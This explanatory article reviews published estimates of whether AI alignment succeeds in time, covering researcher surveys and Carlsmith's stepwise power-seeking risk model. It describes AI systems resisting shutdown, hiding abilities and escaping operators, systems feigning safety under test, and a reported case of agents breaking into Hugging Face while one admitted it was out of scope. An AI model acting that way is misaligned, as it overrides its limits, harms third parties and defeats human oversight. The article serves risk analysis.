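# How likely is technical AI alignment to succeed in time? The published estimates and how they were made

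## What it means for alignment to succeed in time

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces concern about this problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose had better make sure it is the one they want. Alignment succeeds in time if researchers achieve it before companies or governments build AI so powerful that nobody can undo a mistake. Researchers, forecasters, funders and career advisers have estimated the probability of this, and their figures range from near zero to near certainty.

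These estimates often refer to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI able to do most of the work that people do. Its exact definition varies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines AGI as an AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind puts "competent AGI" at the level of the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. (Both definitions appear in Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*.) These differences matter for a forecast because a system could meet DeepMind's definition years before it meets OpenAI's. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI,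 an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, prefers "loss of control" because "takeover" suggests a single plot. He argues that many AI systems with different aims could resist shutdown, hide their abilities, escape their operators and gather resources without permission, and that together they could end up with the power even while competing with one another. If humans hand over power voluntarily, he does not count this as loss of control unless the AIs begin to seek power in ways that their users and designers did not intend. The power the AIs already hold would then make them harder to stop.

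An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People in the field informally use "P(doom)" for their own probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. That figure can include catastrophes in which the AI did exactly what its makers wanted. Carlsmith gives the example of a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. Alignment research would not have helped in that case, because the AI was obedient.

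In technical alignment research, scientists and engineers train models on human judgements, study their internal workings for signs of unwanted aims, and use some AI systems to oversee others. AI governance covers the laws, treaties, standards and institutional decisions that shape how people build and use AI. For example, technical researchers might find a training method that keeps a model honest, but getting every developer to pay for it is a governance problem. Both fields affect whether things go well, and much of the confusion about the published estimates comes from the overlap between them.

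### Three quantities

The success probability is the probability that alignment is good enough by the time it is needed, given the effort people are expected to make. The probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI is the probability that AI systems pursuing unintended aims cause an existential catastrophe. Marginal tractability is how much a given amount of additional work or money raises the success probability. A 60% chance of success does not imply a 40% chance of catastrophe, as the following invented case shows.

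Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI arrives in 2035 and that the surrounding years could go in 100 equally likely ways. In 60 of them, researchers learn in time how to make an AGI reliably do what its developers intend.

| What happens | Futures | Of which end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a method and every developer uses it | 50 | 0 |
| Researchers find a method but one developer skips it to save time | 10 | 5 |
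| Researchers find no adequate method | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

The probability of success is 60% and the probability of catastrophe is 20%, leaving 20 points. Of the 40 futures in 100 without a method, 25 escape catastrophe because the AI's unintended aims are mild or its operators notice in time and switch it off. Five of the 60 successes end in catastrophe because somebody did not use the method that existed. A stricter forecaster might not count the ten middle futures as successes. That would lower the probability of success to 50% and leave the probability of catastrophe at 20%, so the two would still not add up to 100%.

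Written out, the relation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(failure) × P(catastrophe given failure) + P(success) × P(catastrophe given success)

In the invented case that is 0.40 × 0.375 + 0.60 × 0.083, or 0.20. The two "given" terms are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event if another has happened. Neither can be worked out from the probability of success alone. Two people can agree on the 60% and still disagree sharply about the danger, if one thinks that nearly every alignment failure kills everyone and the other thinks that most failures are survivable.

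Großmann points out that a misaligned system may do no harm and that an aligned one may do harm by accident, or through effects outside the model. In a recent case of misalignment short of catastrophe, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed the break-in as a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but carried on because its peers were doing it.

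Bengio and colleagues judge that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with methods that already existed, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. Those incidents were far smaller than a takeover, so they show only that developers commonly leave available methods unused. The pressure to do so may well grow with the stakes. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a responsible developer that slows down for safety may lose ground to a less careful one.

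If an extra $100 million of research would turn one of the 40 failures into a success, the success probability would rise from 60% to 61%. The marginal tractability would then be one percentage point per $100 million. Later sections use a success curve, which plots the success probability against total effort. Marginal tractability is the slope of that curve, and a funder could not work it out from the curve's height, which is the original 60%.

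The grant also improves safety by less than it improves the chance of success. If the rescued future has the average risk of the group it joins, its chance of catastrophe falls from 37.5% to about 8%, so the grant lowers the overall probability of catastrophe by roughly 0.3 of a percentage point. A treaty that made every developer use the method could prevent up to five catastrophes without changing the 60% chance of success.

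### Four choices behind every estimate

"Alignment will succeed" is too vague to assign a probability to. Forecasters must make four choices to turn it into a specific question, and they often leave some of them unstated.

Jha and colleagues find that the machine-learning literature uses "alignment" for three different ideals. The first is that a system reliably carries out the tasks people give it. The second is that it doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends in the setting where people use it. The third is that it doesn't work towards outcomes in which humans lose control. These ideals can conflict. Making a model less prone to invent facts serves the first, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. The third ideal is the one that matters for existential catastrophe, and someone who has the first in mind and sees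 a chatbot follow instructions well will give a much more optimistic estimate.

There is a range of standards even among people who agree that takeover is the issue. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents, have avoided a loss of control, and can safely draw on the agents' main benefits. He lists several tougher tests that he deliberately leaves out:

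- safety that extends to the most powerful AI it is possible to build;
- safety so cheap that a careful developer can keep pace with a reckless one;
- safety that lasts for ever;
- an AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection.

Carlsmith's reason is that a safe superintelligence could help with the rest. That seems a sensible limit for a research programme, but it is an odd reading of "in time", because he accepts that one developer could solve the problem in his sense when it is already too late to stop a disaster. Another developer's AI may have escaped, or the careful developer may hold too small a share of overall power.

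The strictest definition of success is proof that a system is aligned, and anyone who demands it will put the odds close to zero. Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable in general, partly based on results in computer science. For sufficiently expressive systems, whether a system meets a given alignment standard on every possible input is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer the question correctly in all cases. He also concedes that these are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable. The argument therefore counts heavily against a general guarantee, but much less against the hope that alignment will be good enough to prevent a takeover in practice, which is what most people want a probability for.

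The deadline in an estimate can be a date or a level of AI capability, but only the second matches the phrase "in time". Solving alignment by 2040 would be soon enough if AGI arrived in 2070, but could be too late if it arrived in 2035. The choice of capability level matters as much, because methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads a team working on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the field is still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman. Success at the level of AGI and success at the level of superintelligence therefore need separate probabilities, and the second can hardly be higher than the first.

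*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes the "problem profile", which is how hard alignment is, from the "competence profile", which is the range of difficulties that civilisation would cope with. What people do affects only the competence profile. A success probability combines the two, so a pessimist may believe that the problem is very hard, or that it is fairly easy but companies will botch it anyway.

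The computer scientist Stuart Russell is closer to the second position. Transformer reports that he thinks safe and aligned AI is possible but does not expect it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. If he is right, averaging an estimate that assumes business as usual with one that assumes an all-out international effort would produce a figure that applies to neither scenario.

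**Does AGI arrive at all?** Many estimates assume it does, but an estimate can also include the chance that AGI never arrives, or doesn't arrive within the period in question. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows down, continues at its recent pace or speeds up dramatically, so forecasters can disagree about AGI's arrival even before they consider alignment.

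The invented case assumed that AGI arrives in 2035. If that had only an even chance of happening, and futures without AGI carried no such risk, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 20% to 10%, even if nobody changed their opinion of alignment research. The success probability is affected more, because a future without AGI is neither a success nor a failure. Carlsmith would say that people in such a future had "avoided" the problem. A forecaster who counts these futures as successes would put the probability of success at 80%, while one who doesn't would put it at 30% from the same facts.

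### Why people want the number

Most people who ask for the odds are making a decision, usually whether a career or a grant should go to technical research or to governance. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a 2024 post by a writer using the name sammyboiz, argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, that outsiders lack access to the most advanced models, and that a company may ignore a safeguard that slows it down. ("EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.) *Quick thoughts on A.I. governance* describes its writer's shift toward governance after hearing that the two things AI pessimists fear most, too little time and no means of putting alignment progress to use, are both governance problems.

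The replies to sammyboiz's post show that the probability of success is little help by itself in choosing between technical research and governance. One commenter rejected the premise that alignment had proved harder than expected and thought it had proved much easier. Another answered that governance would still be the better choice, whether technical research is hopeless or will succeed anyway. Choosing between the two depends on how much an extra person or an extra million would change in each, and neither commenter had a figure for that.

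The first commenter did think the odds were useful for choosing what kind of governance to pursue. If alignment is very hard, the priority is finding a way to delay AI until researchers can be reasonably confident in it. If it is easy, the priority is keeping obedient AI away from people who would misuse it and preventing a catastrophic war.

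## Surveys of alignment and AI safety researchers

Since 2021, several groups have surveyed people who work on alignment, but none of the surveys below included a direct question about how likely alignment is to succeed in time. The organisers asked whether the field is on track, how likely a catastrophe is, or where more money should go. Inferring a probability of success from those answers requires further assumptions.

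### Whether the field is on track

The survey that comes closest to asking this question was run in 2024 by AE Studio, a software engineering company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 alignment researchers rated a series of statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement claimed that today's research will solve alignment before AGI arrives, and the most common response to it was "somewhat disagree". AE Studio now claims on its website that under 10% of alignment researchers expect current methods to be enough by the time AGI arrives, but it gives no source for the figure.

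The statement sets its deadline by a level of capability rather than a year, which is the right kind of deadline. But agreement on a five-point scale isn't a probability. A researcher who gives alignment a 45% chance and one who gives it 5% could both tick "somewhat disagree". So could someone who thinks current research is falling short but expects a surge of effort later.

The word "solve" may also have put people off. A separate statement concerned significant progress on alignment before AGI, and respondents were more optimistic about it than they expected their colleagues to be. Berg and colleagues describe them as hopeful, or at least not pessimistic. If preventing a takeover requires only good-enough alignment, not a complete solution, responses to this second statement may be the better guide to the probability of success.

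More than 60% of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The wider field may be moving toward the same view. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Neither result shows much about how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone could reasonably want a pause at a 5% chance or oppose one as unworkable at 50%.

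AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through a post on LessWrong, so the number of people invited is unknown and no response rate can be calculated. The company promised a $40 donation to charity for each eligible reply. Most respondents were under 30 and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they helped to lead an alignment organisation. One reader objected that such a survey would mostly attract junior people with time to spare. The organisers answered that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Those figures support counting the respondents as alignment researchers, but they don't show that the sample was typical of the field.

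AE Studio also has a stake in the result. It specialises in approaches it considers neglected, and Berg and colleagues cite the finding as a reason to fund more of them. But they published the anonymised data, so anyone can check their interpretation. The survey's age is now a bigger limitation, because respondents were judging the research of early 2024.

### What a huge research effort would change

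An older survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), asked more directly about the effect of research. In May 2021, Bensinger put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (about 38%) replied. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism. He approached his colleagues there, people at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and two university centres, and some who had recently left OpenAI.

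Both questions concerned the chance that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

Bensinger set an extreme standard for "enough". He asked respondents to compare the real future with that of an otherwise similar world that had made a huge effort on technical safety. He suggested imagining that scientists could run human minds on computers, and that ten thousand top researchers worked together in this way for 200 years of their own experienced time, or two million researcher-years in total, well before AGI.

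The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%.

The second question comes close to measuring the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI. It is slightly broader, because people might live well in a future that still falls drastically short of what was possible. The first question measures roughly how much of the danger an enormous research programme would remove. On the success curve, it compares the point for the effort people actually expect with a point far to the right.

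A funder would want to know how much the first extra researcher-years would reduce the risk, but that can't be calculated from the answers. Spreading 20 percentage points of risk evenly over two million researcher-years gives a hundred-thousandth of a point for each. But the first few thousand researcher-years would presumably be worth far more than the last few thousand, and nobody was asked how much more.

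Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher answer to the second question, nine gave the same answer twice and five gave a lower one. Their comments explain a good deal of this:

| Too little research | AI not doing what was intended | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Builders of AGI might not follow the research even if it solves the technical problems |
| 26% | 66% | Builders may apply a solution badly, competition may punish safe systems, or alignment may be impossible |
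| 20% | 90% | Technical research is necessary but far from sufficient |
| 25% | 30% | A world willing to make such an effort would also sacrifice speed for safety, which removes most of the risk |
| 10% | 5% | A massive technical effort might also fix failures of coordination, such as those leading to nuclear war |

The person who answered 20% and 90% evidently thinks that most of the danger would remain after two million researcher-years. On that view, the case for governance is strong however good the researchers are. The person who answered 25% and 30% seems far more hopeful about research, but only because the imagined world includes political restraint. Another respondent, who answered 15% and 30%, pointed to the same difficulty, saying that the two answers would be about equal if the ten thousand researchers built the AGI themselves, but that if they only handed over a blueprint, the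 builders might ignore it.

So Bensinger's first question does not cleanly isolate technical work. One respondent noted that a world with a tremendous technical effort would probably also put far more into governance and ethics.

The estimates were also unstable. One respondent who answered 50% to the second question said that a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. Another warned that a few more hours' thought, or a change of mood, could shift the answers by tens of percentage points. The comments may overrepresent pessimistic views, since Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates left more of them.

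He had argued publicly that the risk was high, which may have affected who replied and what they wrote. He warned that it could have influenced people who knew his views. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer gave a mean of 80% on the second question, compared with about 21% for the six from OpenAI. Leaving out the MIRI five would lower the first median from 20% to 15% and leave the second at 30%, so their answers don't account for the overall level of concern.

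Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim much like his first question. Among the technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who replied, 11 out of 19 (about 58%) did, a smaller share than he had predicted.

### How likely they think a catastrophe is

Other surveys have asked only about the danger, not about how research would affect it. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran one in 2021 while Bensinger's was under way, and approached several of the same organisations. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small Centre for Effective Altruism meeting for leading figures in the field, surveyed attendees in advance.

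AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveys a much broader population: researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth edition of its survey. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the survey dates from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

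| Survey | Answers | The bad outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% | 23% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
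| AI Impacts, fourth edition | 1,489 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity | 10% | 18% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett counted misuse as well as misalignment, so their figures should be higher than Bensinger's, but their median is a third of his. Part of the reason may be that a smaller share of their respondents worked at MIRI. Only one of the 43 who named an employer did, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey.

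The response format may also have affected the answers. Bensinger let people write any number, while Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had them choose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. Respondents without a firm view could easily have taken this list as a hint that low answers were normal.

The Summit organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent attributed most of the extinction risk to the later effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that it might not be bad. A third declined to count a future as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still shaped it. The median therefore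 combines answers based on different interpretations of the question.

Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. That is a wide spread for people whom the organisers chose partly for their shared concern about existential risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts about the sources of such disagreement, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had specialists and proven forecasters debate their differences.

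Even if the whole 25% came from misaligned AI, the implied probability of success would depend on how often alignment failures are catastrophic. Assuming that success always prevents catastrophe, a 25% risk implies a 75% chance of success if every failure is catastrophic, 50% if half are, and 25% if a third are. The Summit organisers did not ask which of these assumptions people held.

Critics of the Summit survey focused on who was invited. One critic who had attended such discussions estimated that the invited circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another said a fair sample would need several camps, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic. A Summit attendee thought about half of these camps were decently represented. The organisers accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects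 for people worried about it. The results also include only respondents who agreed to publication.

The AI Impacts survey series is less exposed to that objection, because people don't have to worry about extinction to publish a machine-learning paper. Its weakness is non-response, with Smartmania giving a reply rate of roughly a tenth for the fourth edition. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, though a check on the 2023 edition found that most groups had replied at similar rates.

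The apparent sharp rise in the latest median means little unless the questions being compared were worded the same way. The 2023 edition, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents and is usually quoted as giving a median of 5%. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it used four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes, and one of them already had a median of 10%.

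Wording has had much larger effects elsewhere in the series. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Since two such similar questions produced dates 69 years apart, a gap of five percentage points between two surveys is weak evidence that researchers changed their minds.

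AI Impacts has also asked machine-learning researchers how hard and how important they consider the alignment problem. Difficulty is only what Carlsmith calls the "problem profile", and neither difficulty nor importance gives a probability of success without a view about how much effort will go into the problem.

### Where they would put more resources

Before the Summit, the organisers asked attendees whether their community should put fewer or more resources into addressing various risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average rating was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

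The slight average preference for less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work. This split would make sense if the people with later dates think that researchers have time to wait or that the problem will get easier.

Attendees could also pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety ranked tenth out of 14, chosen by about nine of the 58 respondents (15%). Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations all ranked higher.

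This is the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring marginal tractability, but it gives only an order of preference. A field can rank low because extra work would achieve little, because it already has plenty of money, or because another field is more urgent. In papers written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety lacked talented people more than funding. On that view, a low vote for technical research does not necessarily mean its prospects are poor.

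There was also some confusion about what "more" meant. One critic suspected that some people had assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one cause meant less for another, while others had voted to expand nearly everything. He also pointed out that widely read papers promoting work on human takeover had circulated before the meeting. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably formed their opinions earlier and answered before reading much of the material. The timing of the answers could settle part of this dispute, but the organisers did not have full data on it.

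A newer series of polls by the research group CaML also asks where additional money would do the most good. The group put one month's questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers before opening them to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. It uses the term "alignment researchers" broadly, and the panel includes the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Respondents give their percentage confidence in short statements, most of which concern only the next two years. One reader complained that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant. CaML's organisers acknowledged that greater precision might make the polls harder to answer.

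### What no survey has asked

None of these surveys asks researchers how likely it is that a specified standard of alignment will be met in time, given a specified level of AI capability and an expected amount of effort. A usable question might be, "If a company builds AGI by 2035 and safety spending follows its present course, how likely is it that developers will know how to prevent a takeover?" People who doubt that AGI will arrive by then could still answer, because the question assumes that it does.

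A second question could be identical except for an additional, say, $1 billion of technical research. The difference between a respondent's two answers would be an estimate of marginal tractability. Two more questions, on the chance of catastrophe if alignment succeeds and if it fails, would connect the result to the risk figures people already quote.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett took the opposite approach to Bensinger. They asked how great the danger would be if people associated with effective altruism and related movements put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. This is a more realistic change than adding two million researcher-years, but it removes technical research and governance together, so a funder choosing between them would still not know which one had made the difference.

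## Estimates built by multiplying steps

A forecaster can split a large question into steps and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the answers gives the probability of the whole sequence. For three steps, A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) used this method to estimate the probability that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The report concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

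| Step | What happens by 2070, given the steps above | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
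| Serious failure | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't involve every step, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. In a note added in May 2022, he wrote that his total had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate steps, so readers can't tell which ones he had become more worried about.

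He asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he entered low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also invited readers to substitute their own forecasts of AI progress. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total to about 8% if the other figures stay the same.

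### What the 40% refers to

Carlsmith's 40% figure for alignment difficulty is the chance that a safe system is much harder to build than an unsafe one that passes the usual tests, which is different from the chance that alignment fails. If the safe system takes five years longer to develop, alignment is "much harder" in Carlsmith's sense, but it still succeeds in time if governments make every developer wait the five years. If the safe system takes only a month longer, alignment is not "much harder", but a careless company could still release the unsafe one.

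Carlsmith's 40% also uses a fairly modest standard of safety. It concerns "practical" alignment, which requires only that a system not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually receives. Its operators can help by limiting its abilities, monitoring it and controlling where they use it. "Full" alignment would require the same behavior on every physically possible input. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult with methods like today's, but finds the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge.

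His main reason for going below 50% is that training strongly against visible power-seeking might remove much of the problem. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many faults, unless a system actively pretends to be safe. He thinks this is possible, but only some systems would have a reason to try it, and developers will be looking for it. But people will be tempted to overrate their control of a very profitable system, and competition may lead some to deploy it even when they know the danger.

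Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer of the report, wrote in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the section on why people might knowingly use misaligned systems had changed his mind most. This part of the 40% depends little on the science of alignment. A law that made developers liable for damage could lower it without any technical progress.

Multiplying the figures for alignment difficulty and serious failure gives the nearest thing in the chain to a probability of failure. If APS systems are possible and the incentives are strong, Carlsmith's figures give a 26% chance (0.40 × 0.65) that safe systems are much harder to build and that unsafe ones then do more than $1 trillion of damage. The remaining 74% includes smaller failures, and any large ones in futures where safe systems were not much harder to build, so it isn't a probability of success.

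### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers answered questions about the report, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median was about 3%, and seven of the 12 totals were below Carlsmith's 5%. The table shows seven of the 12 reviewers, including the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and the philosopher David Thorstad. It also includes a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

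| | Timing | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Serious failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
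| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith about both alignment difficulty and serious failure, but his overall estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems later, thought people could correct failures fairly easily, and suspected that the values of uncorrected systems would be only subtly wrong. The anonymous reviewer's figure for alignment difficulty was twice Carlsmith's, but the reviewer's overall estimate was less than half of his, mainly because the reviewer was optimistic that early warnings would prevent serious failures. Ranking these people by their views on alignment difficulty alone would put their overall estimates in the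 wrong order.

The superforecasters' figures come from a project by the company Good Judgment. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) described the project that October.

They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timing, incentives and alignment difficulty. Multiplied together, their probabilities for those three steps come to 42%, compared with his 21%. Their overall estimate is lower than his because they gave the later steps much lower probabilities. They put disempowerment at 5%, an eighth of his figure, and their probabilities for serious failure and catastrophe were each about two-fifths of his. They thought unsafe systems would probably be easier to build than safe ones, but that people would nearly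 always prevent or contain the worst results.

Carlsmith moved his estimates only slightly towards those of the superforecasters. The written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, and he had already taken into account that some thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He was especially reluctant to defer on the last step, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, because that is largely an ethical question and can't be settled by a good record of predicting elections or wars.

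In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI used a three-step version from the report's appendix, which drops the incentives step and combines the last three steps into one. Carlsmith's own figures for this version are 65% for timing, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for the combined last step. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. His figures are 1.3 times, 2.7 times and almost five times Carlsmith's.

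That last gap comes from different views of what a dangerous AI could do. Soares expects that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone quickly, for instance with self-spreading nanomachines, and he thinks few systems would be powerful enough to cause a disaster but weak enough for people to stop. Carlsmith doubts that abilities will jump so suddenly, and points out that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. Most of the chance of survival in Soares's estimate comes from the possibility that such AI arrives after 2070. If it arrives before then, his figures imply about a 90% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% for Carlsmith.

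Carlsmith's largest disagreement with both Soares and the superforecasters is about what happens after developers build unsafe systems. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, however, differ most on alignment difficulty, where one figure is five times the other. Thorstad's estimate for that step is 0.1%, which is 400 times smaller than Carlsmith's 40%.

### Whether long chains push the answer down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He was criticizing "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", in which the statistician Nate Silver listed the stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Even odds at each of the six stages give a chance of about 2%, and Trump won. Yudkowsky objects to how such numbers are produced, though one surprising result can't show that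 2% was wrong.

Part of the trouble is that people avoid extreme probabilities. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%, broken into two dozen smaller claims. The smaller claims would need to average about 99.6% each to multiply back to 90%. A forecaster who cautiously gives each one 95% ends up with 29%.

People also fail to properly assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Someone who doesn't know which world this is might give every step 50% and multiply to get 12.5%. The right answer is about 36%, because once the first step has happened, the world is probably careless. The second step then has an 82%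 chance, and if it happens too, the third has an 89% chance.

The disempowerment step in Carlsmith's chain assumes that the world has already deployed unsafe systems, ignored or missed the warnings, and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith says that things would look dire at that point, but he still puts the chance of disempowerment at only 40%. The superforecasters' 5% implies that a world that had failed this badly would still avoid disempowerment 19 times out of 20.

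A chain of steps also leaves out disasters that happen in other ways. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his product a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point more formally by dividing the probability of an existential outcome into the part that passes through a specified AI catastrophe and the part that doesn't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. Leaving out the second part assumes that its probability is zero. The paper also notes that the steps don't have to be independent for their conditional probabilities to be multiplied. The formula is valid, but its inputs are hard to estimate.

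Carlsmith replies that shorter arguments have the opposite fault, because a single question about catastrophe can hide how many things must go wrong, and some events do need many conditions. His three-step version also gives about 5%, though he admits this is a weak check because he had grown used to thinking in six steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) treats splitting complex scenarios into parts as a basic principle, because this turns one vague question into several that assessors can model and discuss.

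The same argument came up again over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk in stages and said he had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also warned of the reverse mistake, in which people forget to multiply and find a detailed story too convincing. Max Harms of MIRI answered, in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, that the estimate still suffered from the multiple-stage problem. It is easy to say that an estimate was conditioned on the earlier steps, and readers can't check this from the numbers.

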